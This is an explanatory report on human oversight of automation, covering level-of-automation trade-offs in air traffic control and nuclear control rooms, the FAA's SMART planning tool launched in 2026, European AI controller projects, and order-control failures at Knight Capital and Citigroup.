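Systems can't always be ranked by how automated they are, though. One air traffic simulation hid all aircraft on the radar display until the software predicted a conflict, then left the controller to resolve it. A single scale can't rank this against a tool that shows every aircraft and suggests a turn whenever it finds a conflict, and the meta-analysis included no comparisons of this kind. *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, by Jamieson and Skraaning, describes the same problem at airlines that wrote policies around fixed levels of cockpit automation. The airlines found that pilots could switch features on and off in combinations that didn't fit a single scale, so they changed the policies to let pilots choose the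 combination that suited the situation.

### When the extra risk is worth taking

Even if the trade-off is real, it doesn't follow that less automation is safer, because that depends on how often the automation fails. Suppose that controllers working by hand resolve 85% of difficult conflicts early. A tool that predicts conflicts raises this to 97% when it works, but they catch only 60% of the conflicts it misses. A second tool also chooses the instruction. It raises the figure to 99% when it works, and they catch only 40% of the conflicts it misses. If q is the share of conflicts that a tool misses, then

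share resolved early = (1 − q) × share when it works + q × share when it fails

| Conflicts the tool misses | By hand | Tool predicts | Tool predicts and chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 85% | 96.6% | 98.4% |
| 5% | 85% | 95.2% | 96.1% |
| 10% | 85% | 93.3% | 93.1% |
| 20% | 85% | 89.6% | 87.2% |
| 35% | 85% | 84.1% | 78.4% |

These percentages are invented, but the pattern is general. The more automated tool is better if it misses fewer than about 9% of conflicts. Above that rate the simpler tool is better, unless it misses more than about a third, in which case working by hand is better. So even a designer who knows that controllers take over less well when more is automated needs an estimate of q, the share of conflicts missed, to choose between the tools.

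The table slightly overstates the benefit of the more automated tool because it treats failures as isolated. A computer fault may hide every conflict in a sector at once, when the controller has the least time to rebuild a picture of the traffic. Controllers may also catch a smaller share of conflicts after a failure as they get less practice over the years, as Bainbridge warned, and experiments that last an afternoon can't measure that decline.

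### Nuclear operators who showed no trade-off

The other serious doubt is that most of the experiments tested only students. Jamieson and Skraaning count four exceptions among the 18, and in one of these, military personnel did a task outside their expertise. The four show little sign of a trade-off. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the meta-analysis may predict how people behave with simple systems that students can learn in a few hours. They doubt that it applies to a control room, where experts deal with many automatic systems that affect one another.

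*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports an experiment in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. Eight licensed crews of three carried out realistic procedures using a computerised procedure system in four versions, from manual to highly automated. During a routine test of the pressure relief system, one valve stuck open, and the procedure could not go on to the next step. The crew was supposed to close a second valve to block the leak. Two later disturbances in the scenario made the stuck valve matter again.

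Higher automation had no measurable effect on how well the crews handled the fault or on their workload. Their situation awareness increased significantly (p = 0.01), the opposite of what the meta-analysis would predict. The level of automation accounted for about 30% of the variation in situation awareness scores.

Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, mainly because the fault was in the valve, not the procedure system. An aid that helps operators deal with faults could well improve their handling of a stuck valve, but the trade-off concerns what happens when the aid itself gives wrong advice or becomes unavailable. Jamieson and Skraaning also had no measure of routine performance, so they could not compare it with performance after the fault.

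The objection about the valve is partly right. A procedure system that can't continue no longer helps the operators, whatever the cause. But they could see that it had stopped and that something was wrong at that step. The failure in Metzger and Parasuraman's experiment was more dangerous because the tool kept working but left out a conflict. A crew that copes well with the first kind of failure might still miss the second.

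Wickens and colleagues also criticised the measure of awareness. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and were scored on how closely they agreed with experts. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open, and may have worked out what mattered only by the end. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that stopping a realistic simulation to ask questions disrupts the work, and that the meta-analysis had itself accepted indirect signs of awareness. Both points are fair, but they don't make the ratings a good measure of what the crews knew when the valve stuck.

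The operators reported feeling more out of touch with the plant at higher degrees of automation. Wickens and colleagues think this deserved more weight. Jamieson and Skraaning suggest that unfamiliarity with new automation, or dislike of it, could explain these reports. This would be easy to check by asking the crews again after they had used the system for several months.

The small sample is a problem for both sides. With eight crews, a comparison of two versions is likely to detect a difference only if it is very large, roughly 1.2 times the spread of that difference between crews. Jamieson and Skraaning later added data from two more scenarios, which raised the estimated power of the test to 94%, and still found no effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). This makes a large effect unlikely in those scenarios, but it isn't evidence about silent failures.

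Small samples also weaken the argument from the earlier studies with non-students. One had six participants and another had three for each version. In both, as in Metzger and Parasuraman's study, performance tended to be worse with more automation, with p-values of 0.16, 0.07 and 0.14. None of these is convincing alone, but combined by a standard method, and treated cautiously as one-tailed, they give a p of about 0.02. This doesn't prove there is a trade-off, because a defender of the trade-off picked out the three trends, and they come from different tasks and measures. But it is a mistake to count them as three results against it.

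### An experiment that could settle it

In a decisive experiment, professional controllers and students would work the same simulated sector after the same training on the tool. Some would use a version that only predicts conflicts, and others a version that also chooses the instruction. After many hours without an error, the researchers would ask participants where certain aircraft were and what each was about to do. Just after that, the tool would leave out one conflict without warning. Everyone would then run the sector by hand for a while. The researchers would record routine performance before the failure, whether each participant caught the conflict in time, and how well the manual period went.

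If the trade-off holds for experts, controllers whose tool chose the instruction should catch the missing conflict less often. If Jamieson and Skraaning are right, students should show this gap, and controllers should show a much smaller one or none.

Such an experiment is difficult because it needs many controllers. A first failure can surprise each person only once, so each controller provides only one result, whether they caught the conflict. Suppose that 80% catch it with the simpler tool and 60% with the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large, the researchers would need about 82 controllers in each group, or 164 in all. Few research budgets cover testing that many professionals in a realistic simulator.

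Regular simulator training offers a way around this problem, since controllers have to attend anyway. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already has a database of licensed operators' performance in training scenarios. It also runs a programme that collects data from both novices and people with operating experience on tasks specific to nuclear plants, which is the comparison needed to resolve this dispute. The question is becoming more urgent in the nuclear industry. *A Level-of-Automation Testbed for Nuclear Power Plants* (2025) notes that economic pressure is leading designers of advanced reactors to consider more automation.

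### Advice that resembles the controller's own

A tool that recommends instructions is useful only if controllers take the good recommendations. Two controllers may resolve the same conflict differently, one by turning the faster aircraft and the other by stopping a climb, and both solutions may be safe. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017), a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, explored whether controllers would accept automation more readily if it were adapted to the individual. "Strategic conformance" is the match between the machine's way of solving a problem and the person's.

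Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested the idea by recording how controllers resolved conflicts and later showing them their own solutions as if a machine had produced them. The controllers sometimes rejected these solutions. One possible explanation is that they were prejudiced against machines, since the advice matched what they had done themselves.

But people are not perfectly consistent. If a controller chose the same solution only 75% of the time when shown the same traffic twice, they could reject a quarter of the replayed solutions without any prejudice, because another solution looked better that day. To separate inconsistency from prejudice, researchers would have to show controllers the same solutions under different labels, such as "software", "a colleague" and "you, last month". If controllers rejected 25% of the solutions under every label, the cause would be inconsistency. If they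 rejected 35% when the label was "software" and 25% otherwise, about ten percentage points would be due to the supposed source.

Matching a controller's style makes automated solutions quicker to check as well as more acceptable. An unfamiliar solution may take a controller as long to check as solving the conflict from scratch. Bainbridge's complaint that people cannot properly check a computer's decisions applies less when the computer's method is roughly the same as theirs.

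A tool trained to copy a controller will also copy that controller's mistakes. If the controller habitually underestimates how fast aircraft descend, a faithful copy will recommend turns that come too late, and these will look right to the controller, who is the only person checking them. Shared blind spots limit sonar aids in the same way. A safer design would first calculate independently which solutions are safe, then adapt only the choice among them to the controller. For example, it would suggest turns to a controller who prefers them, but only turns that keep the aircraft far enough apart.

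Explaining the advice can also make it easier to accept, without requiring the machine to copy anyone. A tool could show the goal of its instruction, the reasons for choosing it, and the predicted result, including how uncertain that prediction is. Reviews of experiments, many of them on controlling uncrewed vehicles, indicate that such information can improve people's awareness and help them recover when the automation fails. For a controller, the most useful explanation may be a picture of where both aircraft will be in three minutes if nothing changes, because the controller can compare it directly with the radar display. Reading a paragraph of reasons would take the controller's eyes off the traffic for longer.

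A tool can also adapt to what the person has looked at and leave the solution to them. In a simulated military intelligence task, 25 students performed significantly better with an aid that tracked their eyes and highlighted a critical change only if they had missed it. Fitts and colleagues recommended a similar arrangement in 1951, in which the machine monitors the person. In air traffic control, such an aid would produce far fewer unnecessary signals than an alert that sounds even when the controller has already seen the conflict. However, it could class a conflict as seen when the controller had looked at both aircraft without noticing that they would meet.

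## The US air traffic planning tool launched in September 2026

On 21 September 2026 the FAA began using an AI tool called Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART) to help plan routes and schedules before take-off, an earlier stage than any conflict alert. It looks for times and places where there will be more flights than the airspace or an airport can handle, then recommends different routes or departure times. The FAA started with Washington's three main airports, including National, near the site of the 2025 collision.

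### What it predicts, and how far ahead

The US Department of Transportation announced in June, in *MODERN SKIES* (2026), that the FAA had chosen the software company Air Space Intelligence to supply two linked systems. The first, Flow Management Data and Services, replaces the decades-old system at the FAA's national command center and estimates traffic and capacity across the country from flight plans, airline schedules and aircraft positions. The second, SMART, is an addition to the first. The contract for both systems is worth $875 million over 12 years, according to *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool in DC-area* (Shepardson, 2026).

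SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and the number of controllers on duty. Suppose airlines have scheduled 42 flights through a block of airspace between 5 and 6 p.m. The airspace can normally take 45, but a forecast storm will cut that to 30. The tool might recommend sending seven flights by a route that takes ten minutes longer and keeping five at the gate for 20 minutes. Without a plan, some of those twelve flights would take off on time and then have to circle or turn back.

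Accounts differ on how far ahead the tool predicts. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*, describes staff considering changes hours or days in advance. The department's announcement says "days, weeks, and even months", and officials hope for six months, according to Flying's *FAA's AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September*. These horizons require different kinds of prediction. Six months ahead, a planner can add up the published schedules and find that airlines have booked more arrivals in one hour than a runway can take, but nobody can forecast a particular thunderstorm that early. The tool's accuracy must therefore vary widely with the horizon, and neither the announcement nor the FAA's fact sheet gives any accuracy figures.

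The FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, also says the tool will "identify potential conflicts before they occur". Here "conflicts" seems to mean mainly clashes between schedules and capacity, not between aircraft. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford used the word that way in June, when he spoke of thousands of "scheduling conflicts" that become delays.

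### Who sees a recommendation

A recommendation passes through several hands, which Pope (2026), in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool to all 22 US en route*, sets out.

| Who | What they do |
|---|---|
| SMART | Predicts congestion and produces recommendations |
| FAA specialists at the SMART center in Washington | Review the data and send recommendations on |
| The national command center in Warrenton, Virginia | Passes them to the facilities that control the affected airspace |
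| Local managers | Decide whether to act on them |
| Controllers | Keep the aircraft apart, as before |

The tool doesn't control aircraft, and FAA staff must review what it recommends. This is about level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the machine suggests an action and a person decides whether to take it. The fact sheet describes SMART as a "planning layer" that works alongside existing systems and leaves controllers responsible for separation.

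The FAA presents the tool as a way for airlines and the agency to agree on routes and times. But three days before the launch, airlines still could not find out whether they were allowed to opt out, according to Raw Story's *Mass airline 'freak out' revealed after Trump FAA's spiffy new tool panicked* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. CAPA's *FAA Administrator* reports that Bedford has denied that the platform is meant to "nationalise" airline schedules. The head of the airlines' trade association had welcomed the programme in June, so the airlines probably objected more to how the FAA introduced it than to the idea.

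### Why planning errors and separation errors differ

If the forecast storm never arrives, seven flights have each flown ten extra minutes and five have each waited 20. The mistake has caused 170 minutes of delay and used some extra fuel, but it put nobody in danger. If the tool instead misses a real storm, 42 flights head for airspace that can take 30. That is more serious, but people can still deal with it. The command center can hold flights that haven't left, controllers can slow or turn those in the air, and a supervisor with enough staff can split the sector between two controllers.

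A controller separating aircraft has far less time. Two airliners flying towards each other at 480 knots each close 16 nautical miles every minute. If they are 40 miles apart at the same altitude, they will be within the 5-mile separation minimum in about 130 seconds. Allendoerfer and colleagues' 20-second minimum for acting on a warning leaves time for perhaps one correction if the first instruction is wrong or the pilot mishears it.

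The number of chances to catch an error makes a large difference. If each check catches a share c of errors, and the checks are independent, then

share of errors that survive n checks = (1 − c)^n

Suppose each check catches only 30% of the remaining errors. A plan made three hours ahead and checked every 15 minutes gets twelve checks, after which 1.4% of errors survive. A controller has time for about two checks, after which 49% survive. A mediocre planning tool with hours to spare can therefore be safer than a very good aid for controllers with two minutes. This is the best argument for the FAA's division of the work.

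The argument depends on the checks being independent, though, and planning checks may not be. If someone enters an airport's capacity as 40 arrivals an hour when it is really 30, all twelve updates will repeat the error, and so will everyone who relies on the same screen. People may then notice the mistake only when the aircraft arrive.

Planning errors can also make it harder to keep aircraft safely apart. If a bad forecast leaves a controller with 15 aircraft instead of 12, the number of aircraft rises by 25%, but the number of pairs that could conflict rises from 66 to 105, or by 59%. Many of those pairs are never near each other, so the real increase in work is probably smaller. The tool doesn't control aircraft, but it can still make a controller's next hour more or less dangerous.

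### Can a manager really refuse?

Formally, a local manager can say no. Whether the manager can do so for good reasons depends on what the reasons are.

The software might recommend sending 20 flights an hour through a neighbouring sector to relieve a crowded one. The neighbouring sector's manager may know that a radio has been failing all morning, or that one of the controllers is newly qualified, and the software may have no record of either. The manager is a better judge of such problems than the software, so a refusal is evidence that the sector may not be able to handle the extra flights.

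The manager can veto a plan that won't work locally, but has to trust that it is the right one for the country. The plan rests on the predicted movements of thousands of flights, so checking it is another case of Bainbridge's "impossible task". The specialists in Washington see more of the national situation, but they see it through the same tool.

Refusals also cause more disruption the later they come. If the neighbouring sector refuses the flights three hours ahead, planners can look for another route. By twenty minutes ahead, airlines have loaded fuel for the longer route and told passengers the new departure time, and other facilities have planned around the change. A refusal then sends the flights back to the crowded sector or on to a third one whose controllers weren't expecting them.

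When bad recommendations are rare, even a careful manager can be wrong in most refusals. Suppose that 5 recommendations in 100 are bad, and the manager refuses half of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones. That makes 2.5 correct refusals and about 4.8 mistaken ones, so roughly two refusals in three are wrong. A manager who has to justify each refusal to headquarters may learn to refuse less often. Recommendations also arrive from the national command center after specialists have reviewed them, so each person in the chain could reasonably assume that somebody else has done the checking.

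A low refusal rate would therefore be hard to interpret. Managers might accept 99% of recommendations because the tool is excellent or because they have stopped checking them. The FAA could find out which by planting flawed plans in training exercises and counting how many the managers catch, much as a navy lays dummy mines to test a filter. It would also help to show managers the predicted traffic in their own sectors with and without the change, since that is the part they can judge.

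### Beyer's objections and the government's replies

Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman from northern Virginia, was sceptical of the launch from early on. On 2 October he said that "a good conversation" with Bedford had eased some of his worries (Graham, 2026, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*). But a week later he was one of more than two dozen lawmakers who asked the FAA to pause the tool.

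In their letter, which Representative Ocasio-Cortez (2026) published, the lawmakers complained mostly about missing evidence. They had seen no safety evaluation and knew of no training for the staff who would use the tool. They asked whether the FAA had completed its usual safety risk assessment or had skipped steps to meet the launch date, and how the tool performs in severe weather, with degraded data or during an outage. They questioned trying the tool in Washington so soon after the collision. They also worried about automation bias, especially among overworked staff, and asked whether controllers and traffic specialists could override a recommendation after local managers had accepted it.

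The letter is weaker evidence of the controllers' own views. It cites "several sources" for the claim that frontline safety workers heard about the launch only days beforehand or not at all, and it includes a question about whether the FAA consulted the controllers' union. Short notice matters less for a tool that managers use than for one on a controller's display, though it becomes more important if the tool changes how much traffic controllers receive and they don't know why.

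Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy replied on television that SMART was essentially "dumb AI" and that "Air traffic controllers will always control the airspace." In September he had also distinguished such tools from the advanced general-purpose models that worry people, and promised "a slow roll into the airspace", Ryan (2026) reports in *Duffy*. Bedford argued that "We'll make much better decisions if we have better decision-making tools" and expected the result to be "transformational". When Air Space Intelligence won the contract, its chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, had said that the technology was "commercially proven" and already in use at major airlines. The company called the project "an entire new central nervous system" for US airspace, according to Pawlyk (2026) in *DOT awards AI contract for air traffic control modernization*.

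"Dumb AI" and "a new central nervous system" could both be fair descriptions of the project, because simple software can have large effects if it helps to decide where thousands of aircraft go. Duffy's reply answers the fear that a machine will direct aircraft, but not the questions about testing, which simple software also needs. Buckendorf's point about airlines doesn't fully answer those questions either, because an airline uses such a tool to plan its own flights, while the FAA has to balance every airline's flights against the capacity of its controllers.

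Much of the disagreement is about whether planning counts as control. The lawmakers cite a White House budget office memorandum that treats AI in "traffic control systems" as high-impact, which requires testing before deployment, an independently reviewed impact assessment and operator training. If SMART is only a planning aid, the FAA might argue that the rule doesn't apply. The safer reading is that it should apply, because a bad plan can overload a sector.

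### Staffing and old equipment

Other critics object that the tool won't solve the bigger problems of air traffic control, according to *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026). The lawmakers' letter cites the shortage of controllers. In April, Senator Kaine and colleagues in Congress (2026) had written to Bedford about safety incidents, reportedly caused by equipment failure, at the facility that handles approaches to the Washington airports.

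The government has a separate programme to replace old equipment with new radar, radios and voice switches, and doesn't claim that SMART does this. Bedford expects the programme's first phase to cost about $16 billion, and Congress has provided $12.5 billion. Duffy and Bedford say SMART will reduce controllers' stress and workload. It could do this by steering flights away from a sector that is short of staff, since staffing is one of its inputs. That would make a shortage easier to manage, but it would lengthen routes and wouldn't train any new controllers.

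The promise of a lower workload is also in tension with the department's aims of increasing capacity and using airspace that is now empty. The fact sheet mentions room for new airlines, cargo operators and air taxis. If better planning removes the peaks in traffic and the FAA then fills the gaps with more flights, controllers could be busy all day and have less slack for surprises. Whether the tool eases their work will depend on how much of the gain the FAA uses to add traffic.

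### Results up to December 2026

On 10 November the FAA announced that it was extending SMART to all 22 of its en route centres. It said the tool had helped reroute 180 flights in the Washington area, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*).

That is about 30 hours of flying and 14,000 gallons in total. It is also fewer than four flights a day over 50 days, at three airports that together handle well over a thousand a day. Starting small is sensible for a new tool, but it gives little evidence of how the tool will work nationally.

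The reported figures don't show how many recommendations the tool made, how many the managers refused, or how many of the accepted ones turned out to be unnecessary. These numbers would be the most useful for judging the division of work. The savings also depend on an estimate of how long each flight would have taken on its original route. A flight that saves ten minutes may delay another flight in the airspace it moves into, so the fair measure is the delay to all flights, including those for which the tool recommended no change. None of the reported results covers safety or controllers' workload.

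The lawmakers had understood that a 90-day evaluation would come before any national deployment. Ninety days from the launch would have ended on 20 December, but the FAA announced the expansion about 40 days before that. Its announcement did not address the lawmakers' questions about testing and training. The FAA also expanded the tool to all centres at once. If half of them had waited a few months, it could have compared delays at the two groups under the same national weather and holiday traffic. It could still make a similar comparison if, on randomly chosen days, specialists recorded the tool's recommendations without sending them on.

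### European work on the controller's own task

Some European projects extend AI to the minute-by-minute work that the FAA has kept for people. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by how much authority the person keeps, which makes this difference clear.

| EASA level | What the AI does | The person's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps to gather and analyse information | Full |
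| 1B | Helps to choose an action | Full |
| 2A | Carries out decisions and actions under the person's direction | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts while the person supervises | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts, and alerts the person if necessary | Limited to stepping in after an alert |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None |

SMART would probably count as level 1B, because it recommends and people decide. The detailed rules EASA proposed in November 2025 cover levels 1 and 2 but not level 3.

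The European organisation Eurocontrol runs the Maastricht control centre, which handles high-altitude traffic over Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and north-west Germany. The centre's ARGOS project aims to have software handle routine flights in quiet traffic, including sending clearances to the cockpit by data link, while a controller supervises and takes the harder cases. That would be level 2. Starting with quiet traffic limits the damage from a mistake, since there are fewer aircraft to hit and more time to intervene. But it also has a controller watch a reliable machine through an uneventful night, an arrangement Fitts and colleagues argued against in 1951.

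The UK's Project Bluebird is more ambitious. NATS, the country's main air traffic control company, began it in 2021 with the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter to build AI that could control a section of airspace in live trials. The researchers train and test their agents in a digital twin, a simulation of English airspace based on records of real flights. The agents issue the same kinds of instruction as a controller, so they choose what to do as well as predict what will happen. In laboratory experiments, people seemed to become worse at taking over when automation made the choices.

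A supervisor of such an agent would have the controller's two minutes to respond, minus the time it takes to notice that the agent is wrong. Human oversight at this time scale is much weaker protection than a manager's review of a plan three hours ahead. The agent would therefore need to be far more reliable than SMART to do its job safely.

Researchers can look for an agent's mistakes without risk by running it in shadow mode, where it receives live traffic data but nobody receives its instructions. This works well until the agent and the controller disagree. If the agent would have turned an aircraft left and the controller turns it right, researchers see only what follows from the controller's choice. They have to simulate what would have followed from the agent's, so the live trial still depends on how closely the digital twin matches the way real pilots and aircraft respond.

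## Stock monitoring in trading firms and in shops

In share trading, machines already make the second-by-second decisions that people still make in air traffic control. At a large trading firm, an algorithm sets the timing, price and quantity of each order, and other software checks the order before it is sent. People start the algorithms, watch the results and step in when something looks wrong. A mistake loses money rather than endangering lives. Serious errors are rare, but they grow within minutes.

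### Who watches what on a trading desk

The table shows how Citigroup's London business divided the work in 2022. It comes from the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), which fined the firm for an error described below. (The FCA, or Financial Conduct Authority, regulates UK financial markets.)

| Who or what | What they watch | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Trader | Their own orders and the desk's exposure | Enter orders, override some warnings, cancel |
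| Order-entry software | The size of each order before it leaves the desk | Warn the trader or block the order |
| Execution software | Price moves and order rates during trading | Suspend individual orders |
| Algorithmic service desk | Alerts and suspensions on the firm's own orders | Raise the alarm, or release suspended orders |
| Risk and controls team | A selection of alerts from all kinds of trading | Raise the alarm |

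The order-entry software has two kinds of limit. A hard block cancels the order whatever the trader thinks, while a soft block is a warning that the trader can override, so the final decision stays with the trader.

A firm can't make every limit hard, because many unusual orders are genuine. Suppose a desk sends 10,000 baskets of shares a year, of which 200 are meant to be worth more than $100 million. In one other basket, a trader types an extra zero, turning $58 million into $580 million. A hard block at $100 million would stop the mistake along with 200 genuine orders. A soft block at the same level would leave the trader to pick out one mistake among 201 warnings. A hard block at $4 billion might never stop a genuine order, but it would miss the $580 million mistake and catch only much larger ones, such as an order thousands of times too large. Software can tell an order that large from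 a genuine one almost perfectly, so there is little reason to leave the decision to a person.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the firm's failure to the program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges.

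1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left it on its servers. Power Peg sent out small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, which now had nothing to make it stop.
3. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. The new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on.
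4. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
5. When the market opened on 1 August, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg.

Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders, a rate of about 1,500 trades a second. It was left with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owed $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but didn't own. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

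From 8:01 a.m. until the market opened at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent a group of staff 97 emails that named the program and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". These emails could have warned Knight, but it had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. If harmless messages like these came every day, it was natural to ignore them. The remedy is to make someone responsible for reading such messages, or to have software flag any error that names a disused function, such as Power Peg, which Knight had not used for nine years.

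Senior staff noticed the problem when the market opened, as a large position began to build up in an account for trades the system could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but nothing enforced it. Knight's main monitoring tool could not block orders, raised no alerts and didn't display the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them. The tool also fell behind when trading was heavy.

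An automatic block would have worked with a wide range of thresholds. Knight's unwanted positions came to $6.65 billion, or about $2.5 million a second if they built up at a steady pace. At that rate, a block at $2 million would have stopped the orders in under a second, and one at $100 million in about 40 seconds.

The staff made the fault worse while trying to fix it. They left the program connected to the market while they looked for the cause, and removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Removing new code is a sensible first step when trouble follows an update, but here it activated Power Peg on those servers too.

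Disconnecting first and diagnosing afterwards would have been far cheaper. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute. Suppose that stopping the program by mistake would have cost $1 million in lost business, and that staff needed five minutes to find out whether the orders were genuine. If p is the chance of a fault, stopping at once is better when

p × $51 million > (1 − p) × $1 million

which is true whenever p is above about 2%. The $1 million is invented, but even at $10 million the threshold would be only about 16%. Staff are unlikely to do this calculation in a crisis, and a junior technician may not dare to disconnect a program that handles 1% of US share trading. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

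Knight had controls, but they did not cover this failure. Several checked orders before they reached the faulty program. A price limit in that program did not apply to orders received before the market opened, which included all 212. One trading group had an automatic shutdown that stopped certain strategies when their losses passed a limit, but it did not cover the rest of the firm. No control compared the orders leaving the program with those entering it, although another part of Knight's system had correctly recorded that the customers' orders were complete.

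An earlier mistake could have led Knight to look for such gaps. In October 2011, one of its desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that desk's system and added a checklist item, but did not ask whether other systems could also send wrong orders.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

On a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell a $58 million basket of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. The order-entry screen had one box for the dollar value and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units box. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the basket came to $444 billion.

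The trader did check the total, but in a field that relied on a failed price feed. The software substituted −1 for the missing price and multiplied it by the number of units, so the field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see. Other fields on the screen showed the correct value, so automation bias played some part, but a blank field would at least have given the trader a reason to look at them.

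A window then opened with 711 warnings, showing 18 at a time. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's regulator of large financial firms, 65 of them were hard blocks. The trader could override the other 646 with one click, and did so without scrolling down. The warning about the basket's total value would have been the most useful, but it gave no figure because of the missing data. A last window showed the correct total for the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

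The FCA's figures show how much each control stopped.

| What happened to the basket | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancelled part of it | 58 | $248 billion |
| The execution software rejected some orders because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended orders during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
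| No control stopped the rest | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Citigroup sold shares before the trader cancelled | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

Automatic controls stopped about 94% of the basket by value, but Citigroup still sold 24 times as much as the trader intended. It would have sold more if the trader had not chosen an algorithm that spreads sales over the day, usually to get a fair average price. An index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

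The people who were supposed to watch the orders contributed almost nothing. The service desk's staff were on leave, and the team covering for them received 284 alerts about very large orders but did not pass them on. As the market fell, this team phoned other desks and read the newswires to find out why. The risk and controls team's software had filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts. The team sent an email about the other eight at 9:31, twenty minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed it up four hours later.

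The trader found the mistake at 9:07 on a different screen, which showed the desk's overall exposure. The figure should have been about +$1.1 billion, but it was -$800 million and falling fast. The trader noticed the mistake because this number contradicted a clear expectation, after 711 warnings had failed to reveal it. Cancelling the order then took several attempts and about three and a half minutes.

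Citigroup's monitoring had already caused trouble in 2018. A client wanted the firm to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, which should not have disturbed the market. The exchange rejected both orders as too large. The monitoring team saw the rejected purchase, promptly split it in two and resubmitted the first part. They did not see the matching sale until the auction had closed, because their display did not link related orders or rank alerts by size. The purchase pushed up the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

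After the 2022 error, Citigroup added a hard block on baskets above $4 billion. Its New York desk had used a similar block since 2013. The firm also cut the hard limit for a single order from $2 billion to $250 million. It tightened a control that suspended trading in a share after a large price move, lowering the threshold from 15% back to 5%. Citigroup had loosened this control at the start of the pandemic, when prices were volatile, and had not reviewed it since. The two regulators fined the firm about £62 million in total.

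The new basket limit would have blocked the $444 billion order, but it would still allow a basket more than 60 times the intended size. Catching an extra zero would therefore still depend on a person reading a warning. The firm could make the error more likely to be noticed by putting the total at the top of the window and requiring the trader to retype it, or by sending unusually large baskets to a colleague for approval.

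### Limits, kill functions and halts

The United States already had a rule meant to prevent errors like Knight's. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, which requires brokers to have controls that prevent erroneous orders, duplicate orders and orders that exceed set financial limits. A broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year. Knight's had done so five months before the failure, and its staff believed that the firm complied. Their review had mainly listed Knight's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, so it could not reveal missing ones.

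European rules go into more detail about who does what. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms to have a kill function, which can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every exchange. Britain kept the regulation after leaving the EU, and the version in the FCA's handbook requires firms to monitor all their algorithmic trading in real time. With the halts that exchanges impose, the main controls divide the work like this:

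| Control | When it works | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on price, value and volume | Before an order leaves the firm | Machine |
| Limit on repeated executions | After a set number of repeats | Machine stops the trading; a person restarts it |
| Real-time alert | Within five seconds of the event | Person |
| Kill function | In an emergency | Usually a person |
| Exchange halt | After a large price move | The exchange's machines |

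The European Commission allows a firm to send an order that a limit has blocked, but only in exceptional circumstances. The firm's risk staff must verify the order, and a designated person must authorise it. This lets people judge genuine exceptions but takes the decision away from the trader, who may have made a mistake.

Alerts and kill functions are too slow to be the main defence. Knight made about 7,400 trades every five seconds, so thousands would have gone through before an alert appeared, and no kill function can reverse completed trades. A kill function also has to do more than the regulation's definition requires. Cancelling Knight's unexecuted orders would have achieved little while the faulty program stayed connected, because the program would have immediately sent more.

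Exchange halts protect the market more than the firm that made the mistake. For most of the trading day in the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index stops all share trading for 15 minutes, and a 13% fall stops it again. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. Since 2013, exchanges have also paused individual shares whose prices move too far from their recent average. These rules work quickly because nobody has to find out who caused a price move or why. For the same reason, they can stop trading when bad news has justified a fall, and miss an error that moves prices less. The 4% fall that coincided with Citigroup's sales would not have set off a 7% halt.

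These rules also apply to AI agents that choose their own trades. The definition of algorithmic trading that the FCA applied to Citigroup covers orders for which a computer decides the timing, price or quantity with little or no human intervention. The limits on value and volume work the same way whether a simple formula or a large language model chose the order.

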